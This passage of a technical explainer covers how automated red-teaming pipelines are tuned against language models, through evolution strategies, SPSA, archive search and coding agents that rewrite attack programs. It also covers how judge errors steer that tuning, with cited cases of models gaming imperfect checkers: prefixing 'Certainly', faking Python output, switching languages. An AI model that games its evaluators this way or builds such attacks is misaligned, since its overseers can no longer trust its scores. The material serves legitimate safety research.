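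The gradient of that average comes from the same logarithm rule as REINFORCE. The random choice is now a whole configuration x = θ + σε, and its log-probability density is −|x − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Differentiating with respect to θ gives (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ, so

∇E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

With n random changes and a step size α, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ_i F_i ε_i

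Each change pulls θ in its own direction with a strength equal to its score.

The list θ can also hold a network's weights. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained game-playing and robot-control networks this way. They note that a policy gradient adds up one random term per action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to episode length, while the variance of an evolution strategy doesn't. For an attacker model every token is an action, which makes the method attractive for long attacks. However, the number of updates needed can grow with the number of weights that matter. Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a policy-gradient method, on most of the Atari games they tried. They made up for it by running simulated games in parallel on as many as 1,440 workers, which a team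 paying $0.50 an episode can't afford to do.

Results on language models are more encouraging. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned all the weights in models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 random changes per update. The task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a set value. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model went from 31% correct to 67%, compared with 55% for PPO and 54% for the better version of GRPO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites work suggesting that only a few directions of change in the weights matter much when a trained model is fine-tuned, which may explain why so few random changes are enough.

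*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies performed about as well as GRPO on a new task but made the model steadily worse at an older one. The weights also drifted about 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO in the same number of updates. The basic evolution strategies update has no equivalent of the KL penalty in the bank's loop, so an attacker model might lose some of its ability to write fluent attacks. The experiments used arithmetic, which a program can check exactly, so they don't test the method with a judge that makes mistakes.

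### Two evaluations per step

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, is a close relative that suits a dozen settings better than billions of weights. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) traces it to a 1992 paper by Spall. Each step draws a list Δ in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random, evaluates the configuration on both sides of θ and estimates the gradient as

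ĝ = Δ · [F(θ + cΔ) − F(θ − cΔ)] / (2c)

Suppose the invented pipeline has a temperature of 0.8 and uses role play in 50% of its attacks. With c = 0.1 and Δ = (+1, −1), the team tests a temperature of 0.9 with 40% role play, then 0.7 with 60%. If 6 of 100 episodes succeed in the first test and 2 of 100 in the second, the estimate is (0.06 − 0.02)/0.2 = 0.2 for temperature and −0.2 for role play. A step size of 0.5 then moves the pipeline to a temperature of 0.9 and 40% role play.

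The team can't tell which of the two settings caused the difference, but later steps use new random signs, so the wrong attributions cancel out on average. Each step takes two evaluations, however many settings there are. With twelve settings, changing them one at a time, up and down, takes 24 evaluations per step, which cost $1,200 at 100 episodes per evaluation, while SPSA's two evaluations cost $100. According to *Laser interferometry as a robust neuromorphic platform for machine learning* (2026), which describes SPSA as a way to train optical networks, both methods reach the same accuracy in the same number of steps under fairly general conditions.

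The difference may be due to chance. If both configurations succeed 4% of the time, a gap of four or more successes still appears about one time in five. A larger c reduces the noise relative to the slope, but the estimate then covers a wider range and can miss a narrow optimum. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies SPSA to a language model. It describes single updates as very noisy and uses the total change over the previous round to guide new perturbations.

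Each term in an evolution strategy's estimate includes the current average score times a random direction, which averages to zero but adds variance. Salimans and colleagues cancel this part by testing perturbations in pairs, ε and −ε. In the invented pipeline, pairing cuts the estimate's variance to about a fifth with 100 episodes per evaluation, but by only 4% with one episode, because nearly all the variance then comes from whether that episode succeeds. Subtracting a baseline of 0.04 would work equally well. If both halves of a pair use the same goals, some of the between-goal variance cancels too.

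For a fixed number of episodes, it is better to try a new random direction each time than to repeat an old one, because random directions play the same role here as goals do in Miller's formula. Qiu and colleagues removed one source of noise by having each changed model pick its most probable next token. An attacker model set up this way would write only one attack per goal, and the target's responses would still vary.

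### Keeping the best

Some settings, such as which model writes the attacks, can't be increased or decreased. Evolutionary search handles them by copying a good configuration, changing something at random (mutation) and keeping the copy if it scores higher (selection). For prompts, a language model can write the mutations. *SAGE* (2026), which tunes system prompts, keeps whichever scores highest among the new candidates and the current prompt, on the grounds that this "ensures the prompt never regresses". When scores are noisy, that guarantee covers only the recorded score, and the true success rate can still fall.

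Selecting a single winner also leads to the repetition problem described earlier. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system, keeps an archive of diverse attacks instead. *AutoRISE* identifies Rainbow Teaming's algorithm as MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into cells by their features and stores the best one found for each cell. For a red team, the features could be the kind of harm and the style of attack. The algorithm mutates stored candidates to make new ones, and each new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. A weak attack on a neglected kind of harm can therefore stay in the archive even when attacks in other cells are much stronger.

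A candidate can also survive by luck. Suppose every candidate gets 20 episodes, and the one holding a cell succeeded in 3 of them although its true rate is 4%. About one in 23 candidates with that rate succeeds at least 3 times, so if 20 of them have been tried in the cell, there is a 59% chance that at least one did. A challenger with a true rate of 8% then needs at least 4 successes to win the cell, which happens only 7% of the time.

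The team can fix this by rerunning the holder whenever a challenger appears and comparing the two new scores. The challenger then wins 57% of the time, ties 25% and loses 18%. This doubles the cost from $10 to $20 per comparison. The team can also pool all of the holder's episodes, so that the lucky run counts for less with each rerun. After 80 more episodes, the holder's record would fall from 15% to about 6%.

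The *AutoRISE* logs contain several examples of this sort of luck. One technique succeeded in 6 of 6 attempts, so the system used it more, and it then succeeded in 4 of 13. Another went from 3 of 3 to 0 of 12. In one experiment, the system ran the same configuration for 13 consecutive cycles, and its success rate ranged from 36% to 55%. With roughly 96 attacks per cycle, chance would produce a spread of about that size. When the team later replayed individual attacks from its finished collection, only 29% worked on a given rerun against GPT-5.4.

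### Programs that write the attack

A language model can also rewrite the pipeline's code, including parts that nobody had listed as settings. In *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes complete red-teaming programs. It reads an archive of earlier programs and their scores, which starts with two programs adapted from published methods, and writes three new ones. The system tries each new program on 16 goals, runs the best on 50, and adds it to the archive. The new programs can consult the judge's confidence as they run and look up which attacks have already failed.

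If a program's true success rate is 80%, its score on 16 goals has a standard error of 10 points, so which of three programs scores best depends partly on luck. Retesting the winner on 50 goals gives a better estimate of its quality, but a good program that does badly on its 16 goals gets no second test.

In *AutoRISE*, the coding tool Claude Code edits one file that contains the whole attack strategy, runs it for 300 seconds, and keeps the edit if the score rises. The score weights the success rate at 0.6 and variety, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets at 0.1 each. Claude Code also reads the judges' explanations. At one point, the success rate dropped to zero with settings that had earlier reached 59%. The explanations, unlike the score, showed that the targets were writing dark fiction that all three judges considered harmless. After one edit, the rate recovered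 to 30%.

The rule for keeping edits is weak, though. The published pseudocode compares each score with the previous cycle's score, without rerunning the old version, so an edit that changes nothing has about an even chance of being kept. Taken literally, the pseudocode does this even when the previous cycle's edit failed, so a bad edit lowers the score that the next one has to beat.

Claudini, another 2026 system, also has a coding agent edit and test code, according to Yuan and colleagues. The agent improves an optimisation algorithm, rather than a pipeline of cooperating models, and the algorithm searches for text to append to a request.

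*Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) changes the pipeline while it is working on a single goal. Several agents plan, write and review attacks, and a graph specifies their order and what each one reads. After each failed attack, a controller model can leave the graph alone, rewrite an agent's instructions, change the graph's structure, or lock the graph, which stops further edits but lets the attacks continue. The controller receives every agent's inputs and outputs, so it can, for example, add a missing link if a reviewer's notes never reached the agent that writes the attack.

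The controller learned from examples of good decisions. To produce them, Xing and colleagues tried up to four actions from the same situation and continued each one five times. They kept an example only if the preferred action stayed the same when any one of the five repeats was left out. This removes choices that depend on a single lucky run, but the test is still lenient. If two actions each succeed half the time, the first will lead the other by at least two successes about 17% of the time.

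| | AgenticRed | AutoRISE | Learning to Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A complete program, reused for all goals | One strategy file, reused for all goals | The graph of agents working on one goal |
| Feedback besides the score | Earlier programs, stored attacks, error messages | Success by technique and target, judges' explanations, sample replies | Each agent's inputs and outputs, the target's reply, tokens left |
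| What survives | The best of three programs | An edit that beats the previous cycle | The trained controller's choice |
| Published usage | $500 to $1,000 for ten generations | 6,438 attacks in two runs, with three judge calls each | About 8 target requests per goal, after 12.4 billion tokens of development |

The ten AgenticRed generations take 980 program runs, each on one goal, if no run has to be repeated after an error. But one run can send many attacks. The best program designed against Llama 2 later used an average of 324 queries per success on seven commercial and open models. In *Learning to Coordinate*, the target and judge together account for about 5% of the tokens, and the cooperating agents use most of the rest. Making fewer target calls would therefore reduce the token count only slightly, but it could still matter if the target is expensive.

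### Feedback, search space or computation

Richer feedback, a larger search space and more computation could each explain the gains, and most published comparisons change more than one of these at once. Xing and colleagues come closest to separating them. They capped every method at 8 million tokens per run on a goal, including the tokens used by the agents, the controller, the target and the judge. The results below are for one pair of models, with 159 goals and three runs per goal. The success rate is the share of runs in which at least one attack worked.

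| Version of Learning to Coordinate | Success rate | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.5% | 3.35 million |
| Without locking | 84.3% | 4.25 million |
| No record of what the agents received and wrote | 81.5% | 4.40 million |
| Instructions can change but the structure can't | 80.2% | 3.90 million |
| No editing at all | 77.8% | 4.15 million |
| Controller without the training | 75.0% | 4.85 million |

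The richer feedback added 3 points of success and the larger search space added about 4, and both saved tokens. Training the controller mattered most. Without training, editing the graph did worse than leaving it alone, so a larger search space is useful only if the search method makes good choices. The paper reports no confidence intervals. With 159 goals, the standard error is between 1.7 and 2.9 points for the highest rate in the table and between 2.0 and 3.4 points for the lowest, depending on how much the three runs on each goal agree. The smaller differences could therefore be chance.

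The full system's main advantage over AgenticRed and EvoSynth is that it uses fewer tokens. It succeeded in 84.5% of runs, compared with 82.5% for AgenticRed and 83.1% for EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs for individual goals. AgenticRed used 5.6 million tokens per run and EvoSynth 5.2 million. PAIR, a simple method in which an attacker model keeps revising one prompt, reached 68.5% with 2.45 million. The methods had the same cap but used different numbers of tokens, so some of the gap between PAIR and the elaborate systems may come from the extra tokens.

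The cap also excludes tokens used in development. Xing and colleagues used 12.4 billion tokens to prepare the system in *Learning to Coordinate*, while PAIR needed none. AutoRedTeamer, which draws on a library of attacks, used 6.8 billion in development and then 3.85 million per run. *Learning to Coordinate* uses fewer tokens per run than AutoRedTeamer, but by these figures a team would have to run about 11,200 goals before its total, including development, fell below AutoRedTeamer's.

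*AutoRISE* compared three search spaces in 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. One agent could change only numbers, another could also add attack templates, and a third could rewrite the whole file. Their average success rates over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%. These results favor program search, but other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The agent with full freedom began by reusing techniques from the main experiments, and its success rate jumped from 21% to 50% in one cycle. The unedited starting strategy also scored differently for the three agents, at 17%, 30% and 21%. The agents had the same time per cycle but not the same number of attacks, and each condition ran only once.

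The agents' own explanations don't help much. The agent restricted to numbers credited its biggest gain to running more attacks per cycle, while the agent with full freedom concluded that running more than 50 lowered the success rate. Both could be right about their own configurations, but results swung by 10 points between identical cycles, so neither conclusion has much support.

AutoRISE's main run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini is better evidence that a larger search space helps. The original techniques' success rate stayed at 1% to 2% for much of the first hundred cycles. Then the agent wrote two new kinds of attack in code, and these produced 97% of all successes. Against easier targets, three of the original techniques had produced 90% of the successes, so the freedom to write new code hardly mattered there.

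Yuan and colleagues tested selection by writing one program per generation instead of three. The best success rate was 6 points lower, but this version also tried a third as many programs, so the reduced computation may explain the difference. When they removed the stronger of the two starting programs, the search stopped improving after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 also gave much weaker results. The search evidently depends on good starting programs and a capable designer model. It also kept returning to the same ideas, and all ten generations used attack templates and mutation.

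### Overfitting to the benchmark and the judge

A search over programs can raise its score in many ways without finding more weaknesses, such as by overfitting to the benchmark's goals or to a particular judge's verdicts. An AgenticRed program can stop as soon as the judge marks an attempt successful, so a single false positive can end work on a goal and record it as a success.

To check for this, Yuan and colleagues set aside some of the HarmBench goals. Success on these rose over the generations, along with success on the goals used in the search. The final programs also succeeded on every goal in two other benchmarks. On Llama 2 7B, they averaged 0.58 under StrongREJECT, a judge that grades the quality of an answer between 0 and 1, while AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0.12. The original judge had counted 96% of the programs' attempts as successes, but a graded score will usually be lower than a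 yes-or-no rate, so the gap doesn't prove overfitting. Human raters also agreed with 91% of the successes they checked. The programs had therefore learned more than how to exploit one judge's errors, although their exact success rates still depend on the judge.

*Learning to Coordinate* kept its lead on 60 goals that don't appear in HarmBench. It succeeded in 84.5% of runs and EvoSynth in 81.7%, a difference of five runs out of 180. It also had the highest StrongREJECT score, 0.698, compared with 0.674 for EvoSynth and 0.665 for AgenticRed.

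*AutoRISE* tested its attacks on new models, but used the same three judges to guide the search, choose the 200 attacks in each final set and grade them. On five models not used in the search, the set developed against easier targets succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. Much of that lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of a model used in the search, on which the set succeeded 88% of the time. On the other four models, the averages are 28% and 19.5%. The set developed against the two harder targets averages 34% on those four, so searching against stronger defences may have produced attacks that transfer better. This set succeeded 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, the hardest of the four.

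## How judge errors steer the search

The calculations since the section on rare successes have assumed a perfect judge. The invented pipeline's judge labels 5% of failed attacks as successes and 20% of successful ones as failures. If those rates are the same for every attack, the errors make the search slower and more expensive, but better configurations still get higher scores on average. If some attacks produce false positives more often than others, the optimiser can select attacks that rarely work.

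### What the score measures

Let s be 1 if an attack really succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge labels a real success as a success with probability 1 − ρ1, and a failure as a success with probability ρ0. The average of its decision J is therefore

E[J | s] = (1 − ρ1) · s + ρ0 · (1 − s) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · s

A configuration with a true success rate of p gets an average score of ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · p. The factor in brackets is Youden's index (Y), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. In the invented pipeline, Y is 0.75 and the formula gives the 8% found earlier. Real successes contribute 3.2 of those 8 percentage points, so the judge's precision is 40%.

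As long as Y is positive and the same for all configurations, a higher true rate always means a higher average score. Bandits, Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search all depend on that ranking, so with enough episodes they still find the right winner. But they need more episodes, because the judge shrinks the gap between configurations and adds variance of its own. True rates of 4% and 8% become scores of 8% and 11%, and the sample-size formula gives

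n = 2.8² · (0.0736 + 0.0979) / 0.03² ≈ 1,500

for each configuration, compared with about 550 with a perfect judge. The budget of 10,000 episodes now covers six configurations instead of 18.

False positives increase the number of episodes needed more than false negatives do. The comparison would take about 1,030 episodes per configuration without false negatives and about 700 without false positives. The 5% false positive rate matters more here than the 20% false negative rate because it applies to the 96% of episodes that fail.

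### Groups with false contrasts

With a perfect judge and a 4% chance on every goal, 39% of groups of twelve contain the differences in reward that training needs. With the invented judge, 63% do, so training appears to have more to learn from. The increase comes from groups in which every attack failed and the judge marked at least one as a success:

0.96¹² · (1 − 0.95¹²) ≈ 28%

If all twelve attacks in a group fail but the judge marks one as a success, that attack gets a standardised advantage of 3.3, the same as a real success among eleven failures. The update then makes the failed attack more probable.

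This gets worse when goals vary in difficulty. In the population described earlier, only about 14% of goals ever yield a success. About 40% of all groups have scores that vary only because of false positives, and these groups make up three-quarters of those that affect the weights. The same problem arises when a policy gradient tunes settings such as the number of turns. If the judge's precision is 40%, three in five of the judged successes that raise an option's probability would be false positives.

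### Is the gradient biased?

It seems obvious that training on these scores must push the attacker model in the wrong direction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, say that it gives a biased policy gradient. For constant error rates, the bias turns out to be mild. If the judge's errors depend only on whether the attack succeeded, the REINFORCE estimate averages to

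E[J · ∇log π_θ(a)] = ρ0 · E[∇log π_θ(a)] + Y · E[s · ∇log π_θ(a)] = Y · ∇V(θ)

where V(θ) is now the true success rate. The first term vanishes for the same reason that a constant baseline does no harm: the average of ∇log π_θ(a) over the policy's own attacks is zero. The gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 75% of its length. False negatives account for 20 points of the loss. False positives account for the other 5, because rewarding failures at random pushes weakly away from the successes.

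The estimate also gets noisier. By the rough measure used earlier for baselines, the squared weight on ∇log π_θ(a) rises from 0.0384 to 0.0736 while the signal shrinks, so estimating the gradient's direction with the same precision takes about 3.4 times as many episodes.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds another factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that for each goal the expected gradient is multiplied by

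α = Y · σ / σ_J

where σ is the standard deviation of the true outcome and σ_J that of the judge's decision. At a 4% success rate, α is 0.54 in the invented pipeline. It is about 0.32 for a goal with a 1% success rate and 0.77 for one with 29%, so hard goals lose more. That does change the direction of the overall update, but mostly by undoing the extra weight that standardising gives to hard goals in the first place.

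### Two corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to repair the update. The backward correction solves the equation for the average score to recover the true reward:

r̂ = (J − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

In the invented pipeline, a judged success becomes 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 and a judged failure becomes −0.05/0.75 = −0.07. With 8% judged successes and 92% judged failures, the average is 4%, which is the true success rate. The formula is useful for reporting a success rate, but dividing by 0.75 also amplifies the noise. When ρ0 + ρ1 is close to 1, the corrected rewards vary enormously.

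The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies ∇log π_θ(a) by a weight w, which is ρ1 after a judged success and ρ1 − 1 after a judged failure. With ρ1 = 20%, these are 0.2 and −0.8. Averaging over the judge's errors gives

E[w | s = 1] = 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

E[w | s = 0] = 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75

On average, real successes don't change the policy, and real failures make it less likely to produce the same attacks. Since ∇log π_θ(a) averages to zero over all attacks, making failures less likely is the same as making successes more likely, and the expected update is again 0.75 · ∇V(θ).

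Uncorrected REINFORCE gives the same result. The weight w is J − (1 − ρ1), which is the judge's score minus a baseline of 0.8. The backward correction subtracts a baseline of 0.05 and takes a larger step. Neither the baseline nor the step size changes the expected direction, but 0.8 is a very poor baseline when successes are rare. It gives an average squared weight of 0.59, eight times the 0.074 that a baseline of 0.08 gives. The baseline of 0.8 would do much less harm with a maths model that gets most answers right.

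Standardising rewards within a group removes the corrections. If every reward in a group becomes a · J + b with a positive a, subtracting the group's mean cancels b and dividing by its standard deviation cancels a. Cai and colleagues point this out and use their corrected values in the update without standardising them.

Their experiments nevertheless show large gains. In one, they trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Before training, the model averaged 20.3% on six maths benchmarks. Its average fell to 17.6% after training without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. If the theory describes the training well, changing only the baseline and step size shouldn't turn a loss into a gain of 11 points. But the errors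 depended on format, which breaks the theory's assumption, and the corrected runs also dropped the group standardisation. A run with uncorrected rewards, the same baseline and no standardisation would have shown how much the correction contributed.

They also tried a real checker, which uses rules to compare a final answer with the answer key. To estimate how many correct answers the checker rejects, they sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model, and multiplied the number TinyV accepted by ten. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks.

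| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules, with some rejections rechecked | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Same, with the forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

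Adding the correction to the rules raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Replacing the rules with a language-model judge gave worse results on all four models and left Llama worse than before training. This result may be the most relevant one for a red team whose judge is a language model.

### When a smaller gradient matters

Judge errors shrink the reward's part of the update but not the KL penalty, which holds the attacker model near its original version. A larger step can't correct this, because it enlarges the penalty's part too. With an α of 0.54, the effect is the same as raising the penalty's weight by 85%.

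El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty then settles at a strictly lower success rate, however long it runs. The gap depends on the penalty's weight. For a starting success rate of 4% and a weight of 1, their formula gives a final rate of 28% with a perfect judge and 21% with the invented one. With a weight of 0.02, as in the bank's loop, both rates are practically 100%. The formula assumes that every update finds the best possible policy, so it shows only that judge errors barely lower the final success rate when the penalty is weak. Most red teams will run out of money well before they reach that rate.

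Their correction restores the lost scale. For Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, the correction only multiplies the reward's part of the update by 1/Y. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they randomly flipped 10% of the failures and 20% of the successes. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, while training on clean rewards gave 74.3%. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% from clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser. A simpler explanation is that the step size was too small for Llama, with or without noise.

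For standard GRPO, they replace the group's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without judge errors. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.5% to 79.1% with one real reward model (a network trained to score answers) and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. They also ran a version that corrects the rewards and then standardises as usual, which by their own argument is mathematically the same as no correction. With the first reward model, it scored 72.8%, 3.7 points below the uncorrected run. That difference is probably due to chance, and it is larger than either gain. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers 58 studies of checker errors, add that these experiments ran without PPO's clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points.

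Any such correction also requires the judge's error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems to measure them, and give a formula for how many labelled examples guarantee a given accuracy. Estimating the invented judge's index to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,560 real successes and as many failures by this formula, or about 140 of each by a less cautious normal approximation. At a 4% success rate, even 140 real successes take about 3,500 episodes, a third of the budget. Maths researchers can make wrong answers by altering right ones, but a red team has no equally easy way to make successful attacks.

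### Rate or fate

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether checker errors only slow training or also change where it ends. They simplify the policy to one that gives a good answer with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and follow the average effect of many small GRPO updates.

Two steps give the equation. With standardised rewards, good answers have a higher average advantage than bad ones by Y/σ_J, so the update raises the preference for good answers at a rate of p(1 − p) · Y/σ_J. Under the softmax formula, p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in that preference. Multiplying these, with step size η, gives

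dp/dt = η · (Y / σ_J) · p² (1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except Y is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1. So p rises towards 1 if Y is positive, stays where it is if Y is zero, and falls towards 0 if Y is negative. A checker with an index of 0.1 therefore eventually brings p close to 1, just as a perfect checker does.

For the invented pipeline, the equation implies that going from a 4% to a 50% success rate takes about 1.5 times as many updates as with a perfect judge. Progress from a low start is slow even with a perfect judge, because the term containing p² is about 40 times smaller at 4% than at 50%, and an attack with zero probability never appears.

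Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped some of the test results during training. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when Y was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning meant a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that at an index of 0.3, the score was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

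So two judges with the same index can need different numbers of episodes, and the gap is large at low success rates. Suppose the invented judge still had an index of 0.75 but made only one kind of error. Telling a 4% success rate from 8% would take about 750 episodes per configuration if it missed 25% of successes, and about 3,600 if it accepted 25% of failures. A red team choosing between judges should look at both error rates, because the index alone doesn't show most of the difference in how many episodes they need.

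### Two attack styles

This reassurance holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for every attack. Suppose an attacker model can write in two styles, A and B, and failed attacks in style B tend to draw long, detailed, harmless answers that the judge often scores as successes.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 2% |
| False positive rate (ρ0) | 2% | 15% |
| False negative rate (ρ1) | 20% | 20% |
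| Youden's index | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Average score | 9.8% | 16.3% |

The judge is informative about both styles, with an index well above zero for each, but B scores higher even though A works five times as often. A policy that starts with equal shares of the two will therefore shift to B. Its average score will rise from 13.1% to 16.3%, which will look like progress, while its true success rate falls from 6% to 2%.

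Running more episodes strengthens the evidence for the wrong style. About 420 episodes per style are enough to show that B scores reliably higher. A better judge could still produce this error, since with everything else unchanged, B wins once the judge's false positive rate on B exceeds 8.4%. When true success rates are a few percent, small differences in ρ0 between styles easily outweigh the differences in true success.

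The earlier proof relies on the average of ρ0 · ∇log π_θ(a) being zero, which holds when ρ0 is constant but not when it varies between attacks, as it does here. Cai and colleagues show in an appendix that the remaining term is the covariance between the judge's errors and the gradient of the log-probability. When that covariance is large, they recommend a more robust judge or error rates that vary with the text.

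Correcting the scores with average error rates doesn't help. Over an equal mix of the two styles, the judge has a false positive rate of 8.8% and a false negative rate of 20%. With these rates, the backward correction gives 1.4% for A and 10.6% for B, almost the reverse of the true values. Using the same rates for both styles can't change their ranking, because the correction then multiplies both scores by the same positive number and adds the same constant. With each style's own error rates, the correction gives the true values, 10% for A and 2% for B. A team with ten fixed styles could measure ten sets of rates, but an attacker model whose weights are changing can produce a new style at any time.

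### Errors that a model learns to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested this kind of failure on a task where the correct answer is always known. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions and four answers per question. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly on a single attempt.

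| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of the wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of the right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
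| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Random errors slowed their learning and lowered their accuracy by a few points, or 13.5 in the worst case. False positives that a model could learn to trigger did far more harm, even though they were rare at first because few answers contained "python".

The two words had different effects because different behaviour came with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the front of an ordinary calculation, and they stopped improving once nearly every answer earned full reward. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code and make up its output, so they stopped doing the arithmetic.

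Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. They trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as its trigger. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Rarer phrases with a positive conditional advantage did too, because training on right answers made them more frequent. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers disappeared before they did any harm. In the two-style example, B is common and does worse than average, which is the combination that led to collapse.

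The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models would perform. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker then made fewer errors, but the trained models were worse. The two-sided range had at least kept the models' answers centred on the right one.

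False negatives did less damage because models learned to avoid them. When one checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that got its answers past the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later. However, a model can't work around a checker that rejects everything in some area. For example, if an attack judge misses every leak of a certain kind of data, the attacker model gets no reward for finding more of them.

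Using a perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse took one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. At one step in two, a red team would need a trusted verdict on half its training episodes, which may cost more than the attacks.

### Errors that come in clusters

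Judge errors can also depend on the goal. If the judge misreads what a goal asks for, it may get every attempt at that goal wrong. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such clusters in 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems, all written by a small Qwen model. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53. For estimating an error rate, eight answers with that correlation are worth

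8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. The clustering depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, intervals and square roots. Xin warns that part of the correlation may only reflect difficulty, because easy problems produce groups with few errors and hard ones produce groups with many.

A high correlation between the judge's errors on the same goal needn't be bad for training. Suppose the judge marked every failed attack as a success on 5% of goals and made no false positives on the rest. The overall false positive rate would still be about 5%, but a group of twelve failed attacks would get equal rewards. The false contrasts in 28% of groups would disappear, and the clustered errors would mostly just waste episodes.

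With 40 goals and ten attempts at each, independent false positives add about 1.1 percentage points to the standard error of the measured attack success rate if nearly all attacks fail. False positives clustered by goal add about 3.4 points, and more attempts per goal won't reduce that. Comparing two configurations on the same goals cancels much of the clustered error, provided the judge makes the same mistakes for both.

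The most harmful errors are therefore those that depend on something the attacker model can vary within a group, such as style. Xin's correlation doesn't separate these from errors that depend on the goal. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size among the unstudied questions.

### From sums to attacks

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and coding. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and the survey includes none that both trains agents and examines errors in checking long tasks. The algebra doesn't depend on the subject, so the formula for the average score, the sample sizes and the threshold at Y = 0 also hold for attacks wherever error rates are constant. Whether they are constant has to be measured, and there are reasons to expect attack judges to do worse than maths checkers.

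Even a judge error that occurs only some of the time is worth exploiting when real successes are rare. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error occur only half the time, the models ignored it and learned arithmetic, presumably because correct answers soon received more reward. An attacker model whose real attacks work 10% of the time has no better-rewarded option, so a false positive rate of 15% is enough for it to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

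Accuracy thresholds don't carry over either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, and judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. The invented judge is above the higher threshold, since it is right in 94.4% of episodes, but a judge that labelled every attack a failure would be right in 96% of them and have an index of zero.

Judge errors may be harder for an attacker model to trigger than checker errors are for a maths model, because the maths model writes the text that the checker reads, while the attacker has to get the target to write whatever triggers the error. This might slow the attacker in finding errors, but it doesn't rule out finding them.

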